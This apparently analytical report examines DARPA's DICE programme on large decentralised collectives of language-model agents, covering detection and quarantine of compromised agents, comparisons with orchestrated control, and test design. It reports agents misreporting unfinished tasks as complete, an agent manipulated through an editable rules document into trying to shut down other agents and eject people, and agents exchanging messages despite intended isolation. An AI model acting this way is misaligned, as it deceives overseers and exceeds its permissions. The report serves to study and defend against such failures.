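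A second, independent check of the 5,900 flagged agents, with the same error rates, would again flag about 900 of the compromised agents but only about 250 of the honest ones. Independence is hard to achieve, because two detectors that run on similar models will tend to flag the same honest agents.

In a simulation described in *DART* (2026), a reputation system isolated all three compromised agents without accusing any of the 19 honest ones. This is encouraging, but the real false-alarm rate could still be much higher than 5 per cent, because a system that wrongly flags 10 per cent of honest agents would have about a 14 per cent chance of accusing none of the 19. Two of the compromised agents also spoiled 60 and 70 per cent of their tasks, which made them far easier to catch than an agent that lies once.

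### The one agent that knows about the mines

False alarms do the most damage when they flag the agents with the most valuable information, and a detector that looks for unusual reports makes this likely. Suppose the convoy has chosen the south bridge, and an hour before it leaves, one drone sees soldiers laying mines there. The agent using the drone's camera puts the chance of mines at 95 per cent. Ten other agents that rely on older reports put it at 5 per cent. If the collective discards the highest and lowest figures and averages the rest, the result is 5 per cent.

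A single warning can justify a large change of opinion. Suppose an honest agent in the drone's position would report mines 90 per cent of the time when they were present and 1 per cent of the time when they weren't, while a compromised one would always report them. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the agent is compromised, its warning should raise the probability of mines from 5 to about 70 per cent. If there is a 10 per cent chance, the probability should still rise to about 30 per cent, which is more than enough to justify another look at the bridge.

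This calculation applies to an agent that the collective already knew was watching the bridge. If any of the 100,000 agents could claim to have seen mines, 1,000 compromised ones could easily make that claim about every bridge on the river, and one more report of mines would be very weak evidence. The collective should therefore check whether the agent could have seen the bridge, rather than count how many others agree with it.

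Removing outliers makes sense when many agents measure the same thing with similar instruments, because honest estimates will be close together. If 20 agents estimate a drone's position and one places it 500 kilometres from where the others do, that one is almost certainly wrong. Removing outliers makes much less sense when agents know different things, since the most unusual report may be the only one based on new evidence. An enemy can exploit this by having its agents repeat the majority view, so that the filter discards the honest agent's report.

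A good compromise is to limit an agent's influence on the conclusion while still letting it raise facts. The drone agent's figure of 95 per cent could count for little in the average, but its footage would still reach the planners, who could judge it for themselves. The experiments provide little evidence on how well this would work, because Lee and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues gave every agent the same information. They therefore never tested their defences on an honest agent that knew something the others didn't.

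### Discounting, challenging, quarantining and expelling

DARPA asks bidders how their systems would "detect, isolate, discount, challenge, or route around" failed agents, whether or not an enemy caused the failure. Some of these responses do much more harm than others if the agent turns out to be honest.

| Response | What happens to the warning about mines | Cost if the agent is honest | How an enemy can exploit it |
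|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting | Planners read it but give it less weight | The warning may not change the route | Many discounted agents can still add up to a large vote |
| Challenging | Planners ask for the footage or send another drone | Some time and a few messages | False alarms can keep the drones busy |
| Quarantining | Only a few reviewers read it | The warning may arrive too late | False accusations can put honest agents in quarantine |
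| Expelling | Nobody reads it | The collective loses everything the agent knows and would have seen | An expelled agent can return under a new name |

Challenging a flagged agent is usually the best first response, because it can produce new evidence. Asking each of the 5,900 flagged agents one question and getting one answer would take 11,800 messages, just over 1 per cent of the mission's total. A physical check takes far more resources, so the collective should reserve it for claims that would change a decision. Discounting suits an agent that is often wrong but probably not malicious.

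Expelling an agent requires something closer to proof. Signatures can provide this, since two incompatible accounts of the same observation signed with an agent's key show that the agent is at fault, unless someone has stolen the key. Both accounts must describe the original observation at a stated time, because a language model can give different answers to the same question by chance, and an honest agent may revise its assessment of a bridge when it receives more information.

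Waiting for proof is dangerous if the compromise spreads. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that the classical theory assumes a fixed number of traitors, whereas a malicious message can compromise one language-model agent after another. If each compromised agent converted one other every hour, 1,000 would become 32,000 after five hours, nearly a third of the collective. Quarantine is the right response because it stops an agent's messages from spreading but still lets reviewers read its observations. Reviewers would need software that extracts facts from the messages without following any instructions in them.

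### Letting an agent back in

If most flagged agents are honest, a collective also needs a way to readmit them. Requiring correct answers during a probation period can favour compromised agents over honest ones. Suppose the agent has to make 20 correct reports in a row. A compromised agent with good information can pass by telling the truth 20 times. An honest agent that is right 90 per cent of the time will pass only 12 per cent of the time.

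Finding out what went wrong is more useful. If the agent believed a forged notice, the collective can delete the notice and everything the agent concluded from it, then readmit the agent at once. If a sensor was faulty, the agent can return after a repair, or immediately for tasks that do not use that sensor. If an enemy controlled the agent, the collective should replace it with a clean copy that has new signing keys, and restore only memories that the collective can trace to a trusted source.

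Sometimes nobody will find the cause of an agent's failure. The agent could then return with little weight and no right to accuse others, and regain influence slowly as independent sources confirm its reports. An agent with a second unexplained failure should probably stay out, but the collective can assign its camera to another agent to keep watching the bridge.

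## Agent groups compared with single agents and central control

A group of agents that traces reports, polls committees and investigates suspects uses much of its effort to manage itself. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how well the alternatives would perform with the same information and computing power. The convoy's commander could give every report to a single agent, or let an orchestrator divide the work and combine the results.

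### The case against a centre, and the reply

DARPA objects that an orchestrator is a bottleneck and a single point of failure. The bottleneck matters more when there are more messages to read. If 500 agents each send one 30-word report, the orchestrator has to read 15,000 words, which is easy for a current model. At the same length, the 5,000 messages planned for a Phase 1 mission would total 150,000 words. Some models can read that much at once, though less reliably. The million messages of a Phase 3 mission would total 30 million words, far too many for one model to read together.

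The agency's complaint that central control is slow is also true only in some cases. A working orchestrator can pass a warning about mines from any agent to any other in two steps. If each of 100,000 agents can message only ten others, chosen at random, a warning takes five or six steps to reach most of them. Decentralisation is faster when the agents that need the warning are close to its source, as when a drone directly warns the leading vehicle in a convoy.

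The main argument for central control is that an orchestrator can see all the information. It can combine the weight limit with the loading list, and notice when two agents are doing the same job or three reports come from one scout. On HiddenBench, a single agent with every fact did far better than groups that had to bring the facts out in discussion. An orchestrator is also well placed to check work before other agents rely on it. However, its own mistakes do more damage, because an orchestrator that misreads the weight limit sends the whole convoy to the wrong bridge.

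DARPA accepts part of this reply. It expects central control to suit some well-defined workflows and says it may be acceptable for predictable business automation. Planning a regular fuel delivery might count as a well-defined workflow, but choosing a route while bridges are collapsing and radio links are failing would not.

The programme will compare its collectives with an orchestrated system only in Phase 1, when the collectives have 500 agents. In later phases, the decentralised teams will compete against one another. The plan therefore includes no comparison with central control at 5,000 or 100,000 agents, where the bottleneck argument against it is strongest.

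### One agent against four kinds of group

The most detailed comparison so far comes from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. (This is a different Kim from the one who studied shared errors on the leaderboards.) The researchers, from Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. They gave every system the same tools and instructions, and compared a single agent with four designs:

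- **Independent:** three agents work alone, and a program joins their answers together without comparing them.
- **Orchestrated:** an orchestrator divides the task among three agents, then checks and combines their work over as many as five rounds.
- **Decentralised:** three agents debate for three rounds and settle on an answer among themselves.
- **Hybrid:** an orchestrator directs the agents, which can also message one another.

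The table shows the average success rate on five of the six sets of tasks.

| Task | One agent | Orchestrated | Decentralised | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 61% | 55% |
| Office work | 63% | 62% | 66% | 56% |
| Web research | 32% | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Repairing software | 52% | 51% | 49% | 44% |
| Making objects in the game Minecraft | 57% | 28% | 33% | 17% |

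On the sixth set, which involved typing commands to a computer, a single agent succeeded 34 per cent of the time, an orchestrated group 28 per cent and independent agents 35 per cent. That set and the software repair set had only 20 tasks each, so any one result from them could be off by about 20 percentage points.

Groups did best on financial analysis because the work divides easily. One agent can read the news about a merger while another searches company filings and a third looks at operations. A single agent had to do these tasks one at a time and covered less material.

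In Minecraft, each step depends on the one before. A single agent could make a stone wall by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the wall. An orchestrator split this work among three agents. One researched the recipe, another checked an inventory that they could all already see, and the third did the only necessary work. Messaging each other took effort that a single agent spent on the task.

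No approach was clearly best overall. Decentralised groups succeeded on 47.7 per cent of tasks, single agents on 46.6, orchestrated groups on 46.3 and hybrids on 45.2. Only the independent agents, at 37 per cent, were clearly worse. Decentralised groups did better than orchestrated ones on web research, office work and Minecraft, and slightly worse on finance and software.

These tasks test how well a group divides work, but reveal little about how well it pools private information, because a single agent had the same tools and could look up anything the group could. In the convoy's collective, the drone's agent sees something that no other agent can look up. A single agent could match the collective only if it first received all the reports, and jamming or distance may prevent that in the field.

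### What the losses and error figures measure

In Minecraft, hybrids scored 39 per cent lower than the single agent, decentralised groups about 42 per cent lower, orchestrated groups 50 per cent lower and independent agents 70 per cent lower. These are relative losses, so the 70 per cent loss is a fall from 57 per cent success to 17. That loss does not measure the effect of decentralisation, because the independent agents never communicated.

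Kim and colleagues also report that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, decentralised groups 7.8 times, hybrids 5.1 times and orchestrated groups 4.4 times. These are estimates, from records of the agents' output, of how much extra work their failures of coordination caused. Independent agents failed on only about 1.2 times as many tasks as a single agent, and could not have failed on 17 times as many, because the single agent already failed on 53 per cent. The amplification figure also did not help to predict a system's success once the researchers had allowed for the other properties they measured.

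Comparing specific kinds of mistake gives better support to the idea that central control catches errors. Single agents omitted information they had already established at a rate of 16 to 25 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for orchestrated groups, 11 per cent for decentralised groups and 24 per cent for independent agents. Peer debate in the decentralised groups therefore brought much of the same benefit as an orchestrator, and most of the danger came from combining answers without comparing them first.

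### Were the budgets equal?

A group that uses more computing power than a single agent should do better even if its members add nothing by working together. Kim and colleagues write that they controlled for this by matching the total number of tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes) between groups and single agents, at an average of 4,800 per attempt.

Other figures in the paper are hard to reconcile with that. Single agents and orchestrated groups both succeeded on about 46 per cent of tasks, but single agents achieved about three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens, so the orchestrated groups must have used about three times as many tokens. The appendix also lists a limit of 10 steps for a single agent, 27 in total for three debating agents and 45 in total for three orchestrated agents.

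If the groups did use more computing power than the single agents, their losses in Minecraft are more striking, because the extra power did not prevent them. Their gains in finance are less certain, because a single agent with three times as much computing power might have closed part of the gap. The comparison between orchestrated and decentralised groups is less affected, because the two seem to have used similar amounts.

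Kim and colleagues cite two earlier studies that also give reason for caution about groups. One found that debate did not reliably beat simpler methods that use a single model, such as asking it the same question several times and taking the most common answer. The other found that the benefit of a group shrinks as the underlying models improve.

However, a group can finish sooner than a single agent with the same computing power, because a hundred agents can read a hundred engineers' reports at once, while one agent may have to read them in turn. If the convoy must leave before dawn, a group that finishes an hour earlier may be the better choice even if it uses three times the computing power.

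### When one agent is already good

Kim and colleagues conclude that adding agents helps little or not at all once a single agent succeeds on about 45 per cent of tasks. This is plausible because a good agent leaves fewer mistakes for others to correct, while the group still has to communicate just as much. Newer models would therefore benefit less from working in groups.

The evidence for a threshold at that point is weaker than the paper claims. One term in the researchers' statistical model measures whether a higher single-agent score reduces the benefit of adding agents. That term was no longer statistically significant once they accounted for their 260 results coming from only six sets of tasks. The term that remained significant shows only that systems score higher on tasks where single agents also score higher. Office work is also an exception, since the single agent scored 63 per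 cent and the decentralised group still did slightly better.

On tasks like those it was fitted to, the statistical model correctly predicted the best design 87 per cent of the time. It was less accurate when the researchers tested three newer language models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, on web research. It predicted that a hybrid would be best for all three, but in each case an orchestrated or decentralised group did better. With GPT-5.2, the best group scored 48 per cent and the single agent 45 per cent, while with Gemini 3.0 Pro the scores were 50 and 36 per cent. How much a group helps therefore varies between language models that score equally well on general tests.

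### What happens as groups grow

Kim and colleagues also varied the number of agents from one to nine. Groups running on Gemini 2.0 Flash performed better as they grew to seven agents, then worse beyond that. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, decentralised groups peaked at a smaller size, and orchestrated groups gained less and less from adding agents beyond five.

Token use follows a similar pattern. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured how many tokens groups of agents used to develop software applications. Tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents and rose in larger groups, while the total kept growing. These measurements show when a larger group uses tokens less efficiently, but not whether it produces better software.

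Performance has not risen steadily with group size in experiments on judgement either. Adding agents did not improve the prediction market, and accuracy in the Flag Game peaked at 16 agents. The best size differs from task to task, so none of these numbers is a general limit. Together they show that a result from a small group cannot be assumed to hold for a larger one.

One reason is the growth in communication. In the groups that Kim and colleagues studied, the number of turns, in which an agent reasons and responds, grew roughly with the number of agents to the power of 1.7, so doubling the group more than tripled the turns. If the same pattern held for 500 agents, a single task would take about 120,000 turns, or about 240 per agent. At the roughly 0.4 messages per turn that the researchers measured in decentralised groups, the agents would send nearly 50,000 messages, ten times what DARPA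 plans for a mission of that size. This estimate extrapolates from a handful of agents to 500, so it is not a reliable forecast, but it suggests that a large collective would have to work differently from a small one in which everyone answers everyone else.

Fixed token budgets also become impractical as groups grow. Three agents sharing 4,800 tokens have 1,600 each, but 500 agents would have fewer than ten each, too few to read one report. A fair comparison at that size requires a much larger budget and a way for the single agent to use it, such as searching more sources or checking its answer repeatedly.

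Far larger groups of agents already exist, but they were not set up to test pooled judgement. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, registered 2.6 million of them in its first weeks. DARPA cites it as evidence that a large group can lose cohesion and behave in undesirable ways even when nobody attacks it. Its members have no common mission, so there is no right answer to score them against. The evaluation organisation METR reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during a security test in July 2026, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. This is evidence that large groups can share information unprompted.

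### Leaders that the group can replace

DARPA also allows temporary, elected leaders as an alternative to a fixed orchestrator or none at all. The convoy's agents could elect one agent to collect reports and propose a route. If that leader stopped communicating, the others would elect a replacement.

Having replacements for the leader largely answers the objection that a centre can be shot down or jammed. Suppose each agent that could lead has a 10 per cent chance of being lost during the mission. A group with a fixed orchestrator then has a one in ten chance of losing its centre, compared with one in a thousand for a group with a leader and two possible replacements, provided that nothing disables all three at once.

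The new leader also needs the information the old one held. If every agent sends its report again, each change of leader takes one message per agent, which is a tenth of the planned traffic whether the collective has 500 agents or 100,000. A collective that lost its leader several times would therefore have little capacity left for anything else. Sending every report to a deputy as well would avoid this, but would double the number of reporting messages from the start.

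Elections help less when a leader is wrong than when it goes silent, because the other agents can easily notice silence. If the leader confidently but wrongly recommends the north bridge, they have no obvious reason to replace it. A replacement running on the same model might misread the reports in the same way. To catch such errors, at least some agents would have to keep the original reports and check the leader's conclusion against them.

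The hybrid groups in the study by Kim and colleagues do not test this idea, because their orchestrator was permanent. They do show that adding peer messages to a central orchestrator has drawbacks. Hybrids took about six times as many turns as a single agent. Their agents misunderstood one another or clashed over tasks at a rate of 12 per cent, compared with 3 per cent in decentralised groups and 2 per cent in orchestrated ones.

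It is also unclear whether the strongest model should lead. Kim and colleagues tested groups that combined strong and weak models from the same company on web research. For all three companies, orchestrated groups did slightly better with a weak orchestrator and strong workers than with a strong orchestrator and weak workers. In the Flag Game, by contrast, a stronger manager helped. The results may differ because the workers did the difficult part of the web research by finding the facts, whereas in the Flag Game they already held their fragments and the manager had to interpret their reports.

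Mixing strong and weak models also hurt orchestrated groups but not decentralised ones. Orchestrated groups that combined OpenAI's GPT-5 with the much weaker GPT-5-nano scored 19 to 21 per cent, compared with 34 per cent for those using only GPT-5. Decentralised groups scored 51 to 56 per cent with the mix and 50 per cent with only GPT-5. These tests are small, but they favour DARPA's approach on this point, which matters because its collectives will contain models of very different strength.

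### Six agents in a live laboratory

Benchmarks end when the task does, so they miss problems that develop over days. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six agents for two weeks on separate virtual computers, with email, lasting memory and shared chat channels. Four agents used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had a human owner, but no orchestrator coordinated them. Twenty researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them fail. The study describes individual cases, so it shows what can happen but not how often.

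Some exchanges were useful. One agent that had learned to download research papers taught another to do it. The instructions failed at first because the second agent's computer had no browser and the website blocked it. The two compared their set-ups until one of the suggested addresses worked. In another case, a researcher asked two agents to move a file, and one refused while the other complied. When their owner later told both to check their email, they posted summaries of their work in a shared channel. Without being asked to, the agent that had refused warned the other that the researcher's request looked like an attempt to probe their systems. The other then adopted a more cautious policy.

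The same openness also let harmful instructions spread. A researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to keep its rules in an online document that the researcher could edit, then added new rules. Ash tried to make other agents shut down, removed people from the chat server, and sent the document to another agent without being asked. In a separate test, an agent decoded hidden malicious instructions but refused to broadcast them.

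Agreement between two agents was also weaker evidence than it looked. A researcher emailed both, claiming to be their owner and warning that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. The agents rightly rejected the claim, but they checked it by messaging the account that the impostor had supposedly taken over. Both accepted the reply that the account was genuine, and one described their agreement as "good redundancy". If someone really had stolen the account, both agents would have made the same mistake. The convoy would make a similar error if it tried to find out whether a scout had been captured by asking him over the radio.

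Other failures came from the communication itself. The researchers told two agents to reply to each other's messages, and the exchange continued for at least nine days. It used only about 60,000 tokens, but the agents had no rule for stopping. Another failure occurred when one agent mistook its own messages in a shared channel for those of a twin and began posting its source code to compare the two. A second agent correctly diagnosed the confusion but did not intervene, so its diagnosis did not correct the mistake.

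An orchestrator might have ended the nine-day conversation, but a simple limit on messages would have done so too. If the orchestrator had itself adopted the altered rules, it would have been much less help against them, because it could have passed them to every agent. It would also have needed to check the agents' work directly, since Shapira and colleagues found that agents sometimes reported unfinished tasks as complete. They did not test an orchestrated version, so their study does not show which design is safer.

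### A large model directing smaller ones

Military demonstrations so far have tended to test whether agents can carry out a plan. Jacobs's *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests* describes a demonstration by the American start-up Scout AI at an undisclosed site in central California. The description is based partly on what the company told Wired. An operator entered a command into a system called Fury Orchestrator. A model with more than 100 billion parameters (the numbers set during training) planned the mission and sent commands to models about a tenth of that size on a ground vehicle and several drones.

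The smaller models turned these orders into commands for the vehicles' driving and flight software. The ground vehicle drove to its position and released the drones, which flew towards an unarmed truck. One drone destroyed the truck with an explosive charge, without human intervention during the attack.

If the account is accurate, a language model can turn a short command into coordinated action by several machines. The company's chief executive, Colby Adcock, says the system adapts, unlike older military software, which follows a fixed script. That remains a company claim, because one successful run against a test target does not show how the system handles surprises. Scout AI estimates that the system needs at least another year of development. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Wired that it is hard to verify that such models behave reliably and securely.

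The design also resembles the central control that DARPA wants to replace, although each machine works out its own detailed movements. A demonstration of decentralised judgement would have to show what happens when the large model drops out. Jacobs does not describe such a failure, or a comparison with a single agent or ordinary software.

More importantly for pooled judgement, the demonstration did not test whether the system could choose between conflicting reports. The drones had to find and hit a truck that the testers had provided, and the account mentions no decoys, false reports or compromised machines. If one drone identified the truck as an enemy vehicle and another saw farm workers loading it, the system would have to decide which report to believe before it acted.

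## What would show a collective advantage

Scout AI's demonstration could not show a collective advantage, because no other system attempted the same mission. A collective has an advantage only if it does better than simpler systems with the same information and resources. To make such a claim testable, the testers have to say beforehand which result would refute it. They could test the claim that a decentralised collective of 500 agents makes the right choice on missions like the convoy's more often than each of four alternatives. If any alternative did as well over enough missions, the claim would be false for missions of that kind.

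### Missions with known answers

The testers can generate hundreds of missions of one type. For each mission they invent a river, two bridges and a convoy, decide what is true, and give every agent its own part of the evidence. Invented places stop the models from relying on what they learned in training.

Only some of the missions should be hidden profiles, because if the shared facts always pointed to the wrong bridge, a collective could get a perfect score by choosing the other one without pooling anything. The shared facts should point to the right bridge in some of the remaining missions. In the rest, the evidence should be inconclusive, so that the best decision is to send a drone or wait.

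The simulation also needs shared errors. If every simulated camera had its own random fault, a large group would perform better in the simulation than in the field.

### Four systems to beat

The simplest alternative is the collective's best single member, working from its own information. The testers have to choose it by its results on practice missions, because if they chose it after the test, they might pick the luckiest agent. If 500 agents each chose between two bridges by tossing a coin on every mission, about 16 would get five missions in a row right.

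A collective gains from communication only if it beats an independent vote, in which every agent records a judgement without reading any messages and a program counts the votes. In the debate experiments with small models, the independent vote beat every form of discussion.

A single agent given every fact provides a full-information baseline for the collective. If the collective is right 60 per cent of the time and this agent 90 per cent, the group is probably failing to pool its facts. If both are right 60 per cent of the time, the main limit is the evidence or the models' reasoning, so better discussion is unlikely to help much. With 100,000 reports, the single agent would need a search tool.

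The last alternative is a strong orchestrated system, which should be built by people who want it to outperform the collective. It should have deputies that can replace the orchestrator, layers of agents that sort reports, provenance records, and the same methods the collective has for catching compromised agents. Otherwise the test might show only that a system with backups outlasts one without them.

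### Equal budgets

All the systems need the same limits on computing power, time and messages. If the systems use different models, processor time is a better measure of computing power than the number of tokens, because a large model can use many times as much computation per token as a small one. The limits should also cover practice runs, or a team could gain an advantage by tuning its system for longer.

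Messages are harder to compare because the agent with every fact does not need to consult other agents. The reports still have to reach it, so the testers should count the messages that deliver them. They should also count words, because a system could otherwise lower its message count by packing a hundred reports into one message.

The best system may depend on how much computing power and time are available. Voting might work better than discussion when each agent can call its model only once, but worse when each can call it ten times. Testing the systems at several such limits would help a commander choose the one that suits the conditions.

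### What to measure

Accuracy alone can hide serious faults, so the testers need several measures.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of missions with the right decision | Poor decisions |
| Calibration | Stated confidence compared with how often the group is right | Too much or too little confidence |
| Private facts used | Share of decisive private facts that change the decision when the testers change them | Right answers for the wrong reasons |
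| Error correlation | Similarity of the agents' errors before and after discussion | Agents that copy one another |
| Confident wrong consensus | Share of missions in which at least 90 per cent of agents back a wrong answer and the group is at least 90 per cent confident | Mistakes that nobody is likely to question |
| Honest agents expelled | Share of honest agents expelled, and decisive facts lost with them | Defences that do more harm than good |
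| Recovery after compromise | Time, messages and final accuracy, compared with the same mission without compromise | Lasting damage |

A well-calibrated group is right about 90 per cent of the time when it states 90 per cent confidence. If it states that confidence in 100 missions and is right in only 70, it is overconfident.

Good calibration does not make a group useful, though. Suppose the north bridge is safe in 60 per cent of missions. A group that always puts the chance at 60 per cent is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the commander distinguish safer missions from riskier ones. Another group might say 95 per cent in half of the missions and 25 per cent in the rest, and be right about both rates. It is also perfectly calibrated, but it tells the commander far more. The average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better, is 0.24 for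 the first group and about 0.12 for the second.

Testers can check whether a group used a private fact by running a mission in two versions that differ only in that fact. Reading the group's messages is not enough, because agents can mention a fact and then ignore it. In the convoy's case, the tankers could weigh 30 tonnes in one version and 15 in the other. The north bridge can carry 20 tonnes, so the right choice changes from south to north. A group that chooses south both times has not used the loading list properly. Because language models' answers vary, testers should run each version several times.

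Close agreement after a discussion is a warning sign if the agents' errors have become more alike while their accuracy has stayed the same. Otherwise it may just mean that the agents have all learned the truth. To measure false alarms, the testers also need missions with no compromised agents, in which every expulsion is a mistake.

### Changing one condition at a time

A standard test might use 500 agents from four model families, with working links and no deception. The testers could then change one condition while keeping the others fixed:

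- The agents come from one model family, or from ten.
- Compromised agents make up 10, 20 or 33 per cent of the group.
- The network loses 10, 30 or 50 per cent of its links.

Each change has to apply to all the systems. If half the links fail, the orchestrator should lose reports too, and if the enemy can compromise any agent, it should be able to compromise an orchestrator or a temporary leader.

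Tests of group size need extra care because new agents can bring new information. If 5,000 agents hold ten times as many useful facts as 500 and make better decisions, the improvement may come from the extra facts rather than the extra agents. One series of tests should therefore spread the same facts over more agents, and another should give each new agent a new fact.

Some conditions will do more harm together than separately. Lost links may matter little when all the agents are honest, but a great deal when agents need to check a forged report. Once the testers know the effect of each condition alone, they should test a few combinations, starting with deception and lost links, which an enemy would probably use together.

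### Why 100,000 agents count as one trial

In a single run, all the agents face the same mission, weather and planted lies, and they read one another's messages. If 100,000 of them choose the south bridge and it is the right choice, that counts as one correct decision by the collective. If their errors had a correlation of 0.9, their 100,000 verdicts would be equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones under the formula for the effective number.

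Repeating the same mission adds less evidence than trying a new one. Suppose a collective succeeds 90 per cent of the time on half of all possible missions and 30 per cent on the other half, so its true success rate is 60 per cent. The table shows how far the measured rate would typically be from the true rate in three tests of 1,000 runs each.

| Test | Typical error |
|---|---|
| 10 missions, 100 runs each | 9.6 percentage points |
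| 100 missions, 10 runs each | 3.2 percentage points |
| 1,000 missions, one run each | 1.5 percentage points |

The strength of the evidence depends mostly on the number of different scenarios tested. In its answers to bidders, DARPA distinguishes a scenario, which is one situation with its own starting conditions and events, from a use case, such as moving fuel and supplies. A sample of ten scenarios might happen to include seven easy ones, and running each a hundred times would not correct that. A claim about military judgement in general would also need several use cases.

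### How many missions are enough?

Suppose the collective and the orchestrated system attempt the same missions, and the collective is right in 80 per cent of them and the orchestrated system in 70 per cent. Suppose also that both are right in 65 per cent. Then only the collective is right in 15 per cent, only the orchestrated system is right in 5 per cent, and both are wrong in the remaining 15 per cent. Only the 20 per cent of missions in which exactly one system is right help to show which is more accurate.

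In a test of 20 missions, the collective would win about three of about four of these. That is very weak evidence, since a fair coin comes up heads at least three times in four tosses 31 per cent of the time. In a test of 155 missions, it would win about 23 of about 31. A fair coin comes up heads at least 23 times in 31 tosses only about 0.5 per cent of the time.

Actual results will vary around these averages. If both systems attempted the same 155 missions, the testers would have about an 80 per cent chance of finding a statistically significant difference at the usual 5 per cent level. If the systems attempted different missions, each would need about 290, because one might get an easier set. Detecting a gap half as large would take roughly four times as many missions.

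Testing for rare disasters also requires many missions. To be 95 per cent confident that a collective reaches a confident wrong consensus in fewer than 1 per cent of missions, testers would need to run about 300 missions without a single case.

At DARPA's planned traffic, 155 missions with 100,000 agents would involve 155 million messages. Smaller groups give much more evidence for the same number of messages. The standard test and the changes to model mix, compromise and links listed above make nine conditions. Running 155 missions under each condition for the collective and each of its four rivals would take about 7,000 runs. With 500 agents and 5,000 messages per run, that is at most 35 million messages, about as many as in 35 missions with 100,000 agents.

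Most of the testing should therefore use smaller groups, but the testers should repeat the main comparison at full size. They should also name that comparison in advance, because among 20 comparisons, one would be expected to look significant by chance even if none of the differences were real.

### How DICE measures success

The main outcome measure in DICE is the mission success rate. In a presentation to bidders in May 2026, DARPA described three experiments. The first tests whether a decentralised system can handle more agents and messages than a central one. The second tests whether it recovers better when agents fail, are compromised or go rogue. The third tests whether individual agents keep to their roles when they receive bad or conflicting information.

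DARPA measures a mission's complexity by the number of agents, roles and messages it requires. These counts describe the size of an operation but not how hard it is to judge the evidence. Delivering fuel to 500 depots could take thousands of messages even if no reports conflicted, while four messages were enough to choose the right bridge. A wasteful collective could also seem to handle more complex missions just by sending more messages.

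Some systems barely use messages. One bidder described agents that coordinate by reading and changing a shared environment, and asked DARPA whether these agents would count as sending zero messages. DARPA replied that teams using this approach should propose their own definition of an interaction. Without a common definition, the test could favour systems whose communication is hard to count.

DARPA measures recovery by counting the messages that the agents need to replan after a disturbance, and aims for a return to the original success rate. This target can favour a worse system. A collective that falls from 50 to 40 per cent and returns to 50 has fully recovered, while one that falls from 90 to 80 per cent and stays there has not, although it still succeeds far more often. A recovery that takes few messages can also be slow, since each message may have to wait for a working link. DARPA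 accepts that full recovery may sometimes be impossible and expects the acceptable level to depend on the scenario.

One proposed measure of coherence, which describes how consistently an agent keeps to its role, starts by dividing the agent's average squared error into two parts. Bias is how far its answers are from the truth on average, and variance is how much they vary from one attempt to the next. DARPA suggests

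incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance).

A good coherence score is no evidence that an agent's beliefs are true. Suppose the north bridge can carry 20 tonnes. An agent that always estimates 40 tonnes has a bias of 20 and no variance, so its incoherence is 0, the best possible score. Another agent's estimates average 20 tonnes but are typically off by 2. It has no bias and a variance of 4, so its incoherence is 1, the worst possible score. The convoy would be much safer with the second agent's estimates. The measure can still help show whether an agent behaves consistently over thousands of steps, and DARPA treats coherence as separate from success at a task.

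DARPA's main metrics do not include calibration, the use of private facts or the number of honest agents expelled. The test team could add these, since DARPA wants the team to refine the metrics for each use case.

### A comparison that ends too early

DICE compares its collectives with an orchestrated system in the eighth month. The rules offer some protection against that system being unfairly weak. The test team builds it, gives it to the competing teams two months before the contest and may keep improving it. The competing teams can also try their own versions. Organisations in the test team may not compete, so they have no decentralised entry of their own to favour.

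The test team also provides the computing power for the formal evaluations, so it could easily set a common limit, but DARPA does not appear to require one.

DARPA's schedule lists four play-offs against the orchestrated system but not the number of missions in each. If each were a single mission, a team with no real advantage would win all four about 6 per cent of the time. With eight such teams and independent results, the chance that at least one would win all four is about 40 per cent. DARPA told bidders that it expects statistical guarantees rather than identical outcomes from run to run, so one win would show little. It also expects evaluations to cover a range of conditions within hours or days, not weeks, which limits the number of full-size missions.

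The more serious gap is that the comparison with the orchestrated system may include few attacks. The target for Phase 1 is to cope with the benign failure of 20 per cent of agents, such as agents that stop responding. The planned experiments also mention compromised and rogue agents, so the comparison may include some misconduct. But DARPA told bidders that Phase 1 would focus mainly on benign conditions and Phase 2 on robustness against adversaries, and the plan no longer includes the orchestrated system in Phase 2.

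Suppose three decentralised teams play one another under attack and succeed in 50, 55 and 60 per cent of missions, while a good orchestrated system would succeed in 70 per cent. The team with 60 per cent would win, and nobody would learn that central control would have done better. Such contests are still useful, because opponents that look for each other's weaknesses are closer to a real enemy than a fixed test is. DARPA could keep that benefit and also compare the teams with central control by entering the orchestrated system as another competitor.

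For this comparison, someone would have to pay to extend the orchestrated system to 5,000 and then 100,000 agents. But if a well-built version failed at that size, that would be the best evidence yet for DARPA's claim that a centre becomes a bottleneck. Other researchers may be able to run the comparison, because DARPA expects to release the test platform publicly, except for some restricted Phase 3 missions.

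DARPA's presentation sets ambitious targets for collectives, which should tolerate 20 per cent Byzantine agents in Phase 2 and 33 per cent failed or compromised agents in Phase 3. In a group of 100,000, the Phase 3 target is 33,000 agents, just below the classical limit of 33,333. If these agents were spread at random and every agent had ten neighbours, about a fifth of the honest agents would have more than four compromised neighbours, too many to handle by discarding extreme values. To meet the target, a collective would have to rely on something else, such as signatures or evidence that agents can check.

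### Agents that misbehave on instruction

DARPA plans to tell some agents to misbehave. This test is cheap and repeatable, and the testers will know exactly which agents they told to misbehave. But these agents may be easier or harder to detect than agents that misbehave in actual use.

Agents told to lie could be easier to catch because they may exaggerate, refuse or reveal their instructions. Several copies with the same instructions may also lie in a similar style, which a detector could learn to recognise. A loyal agent that has read a forged notice about mines would show none of these signs.

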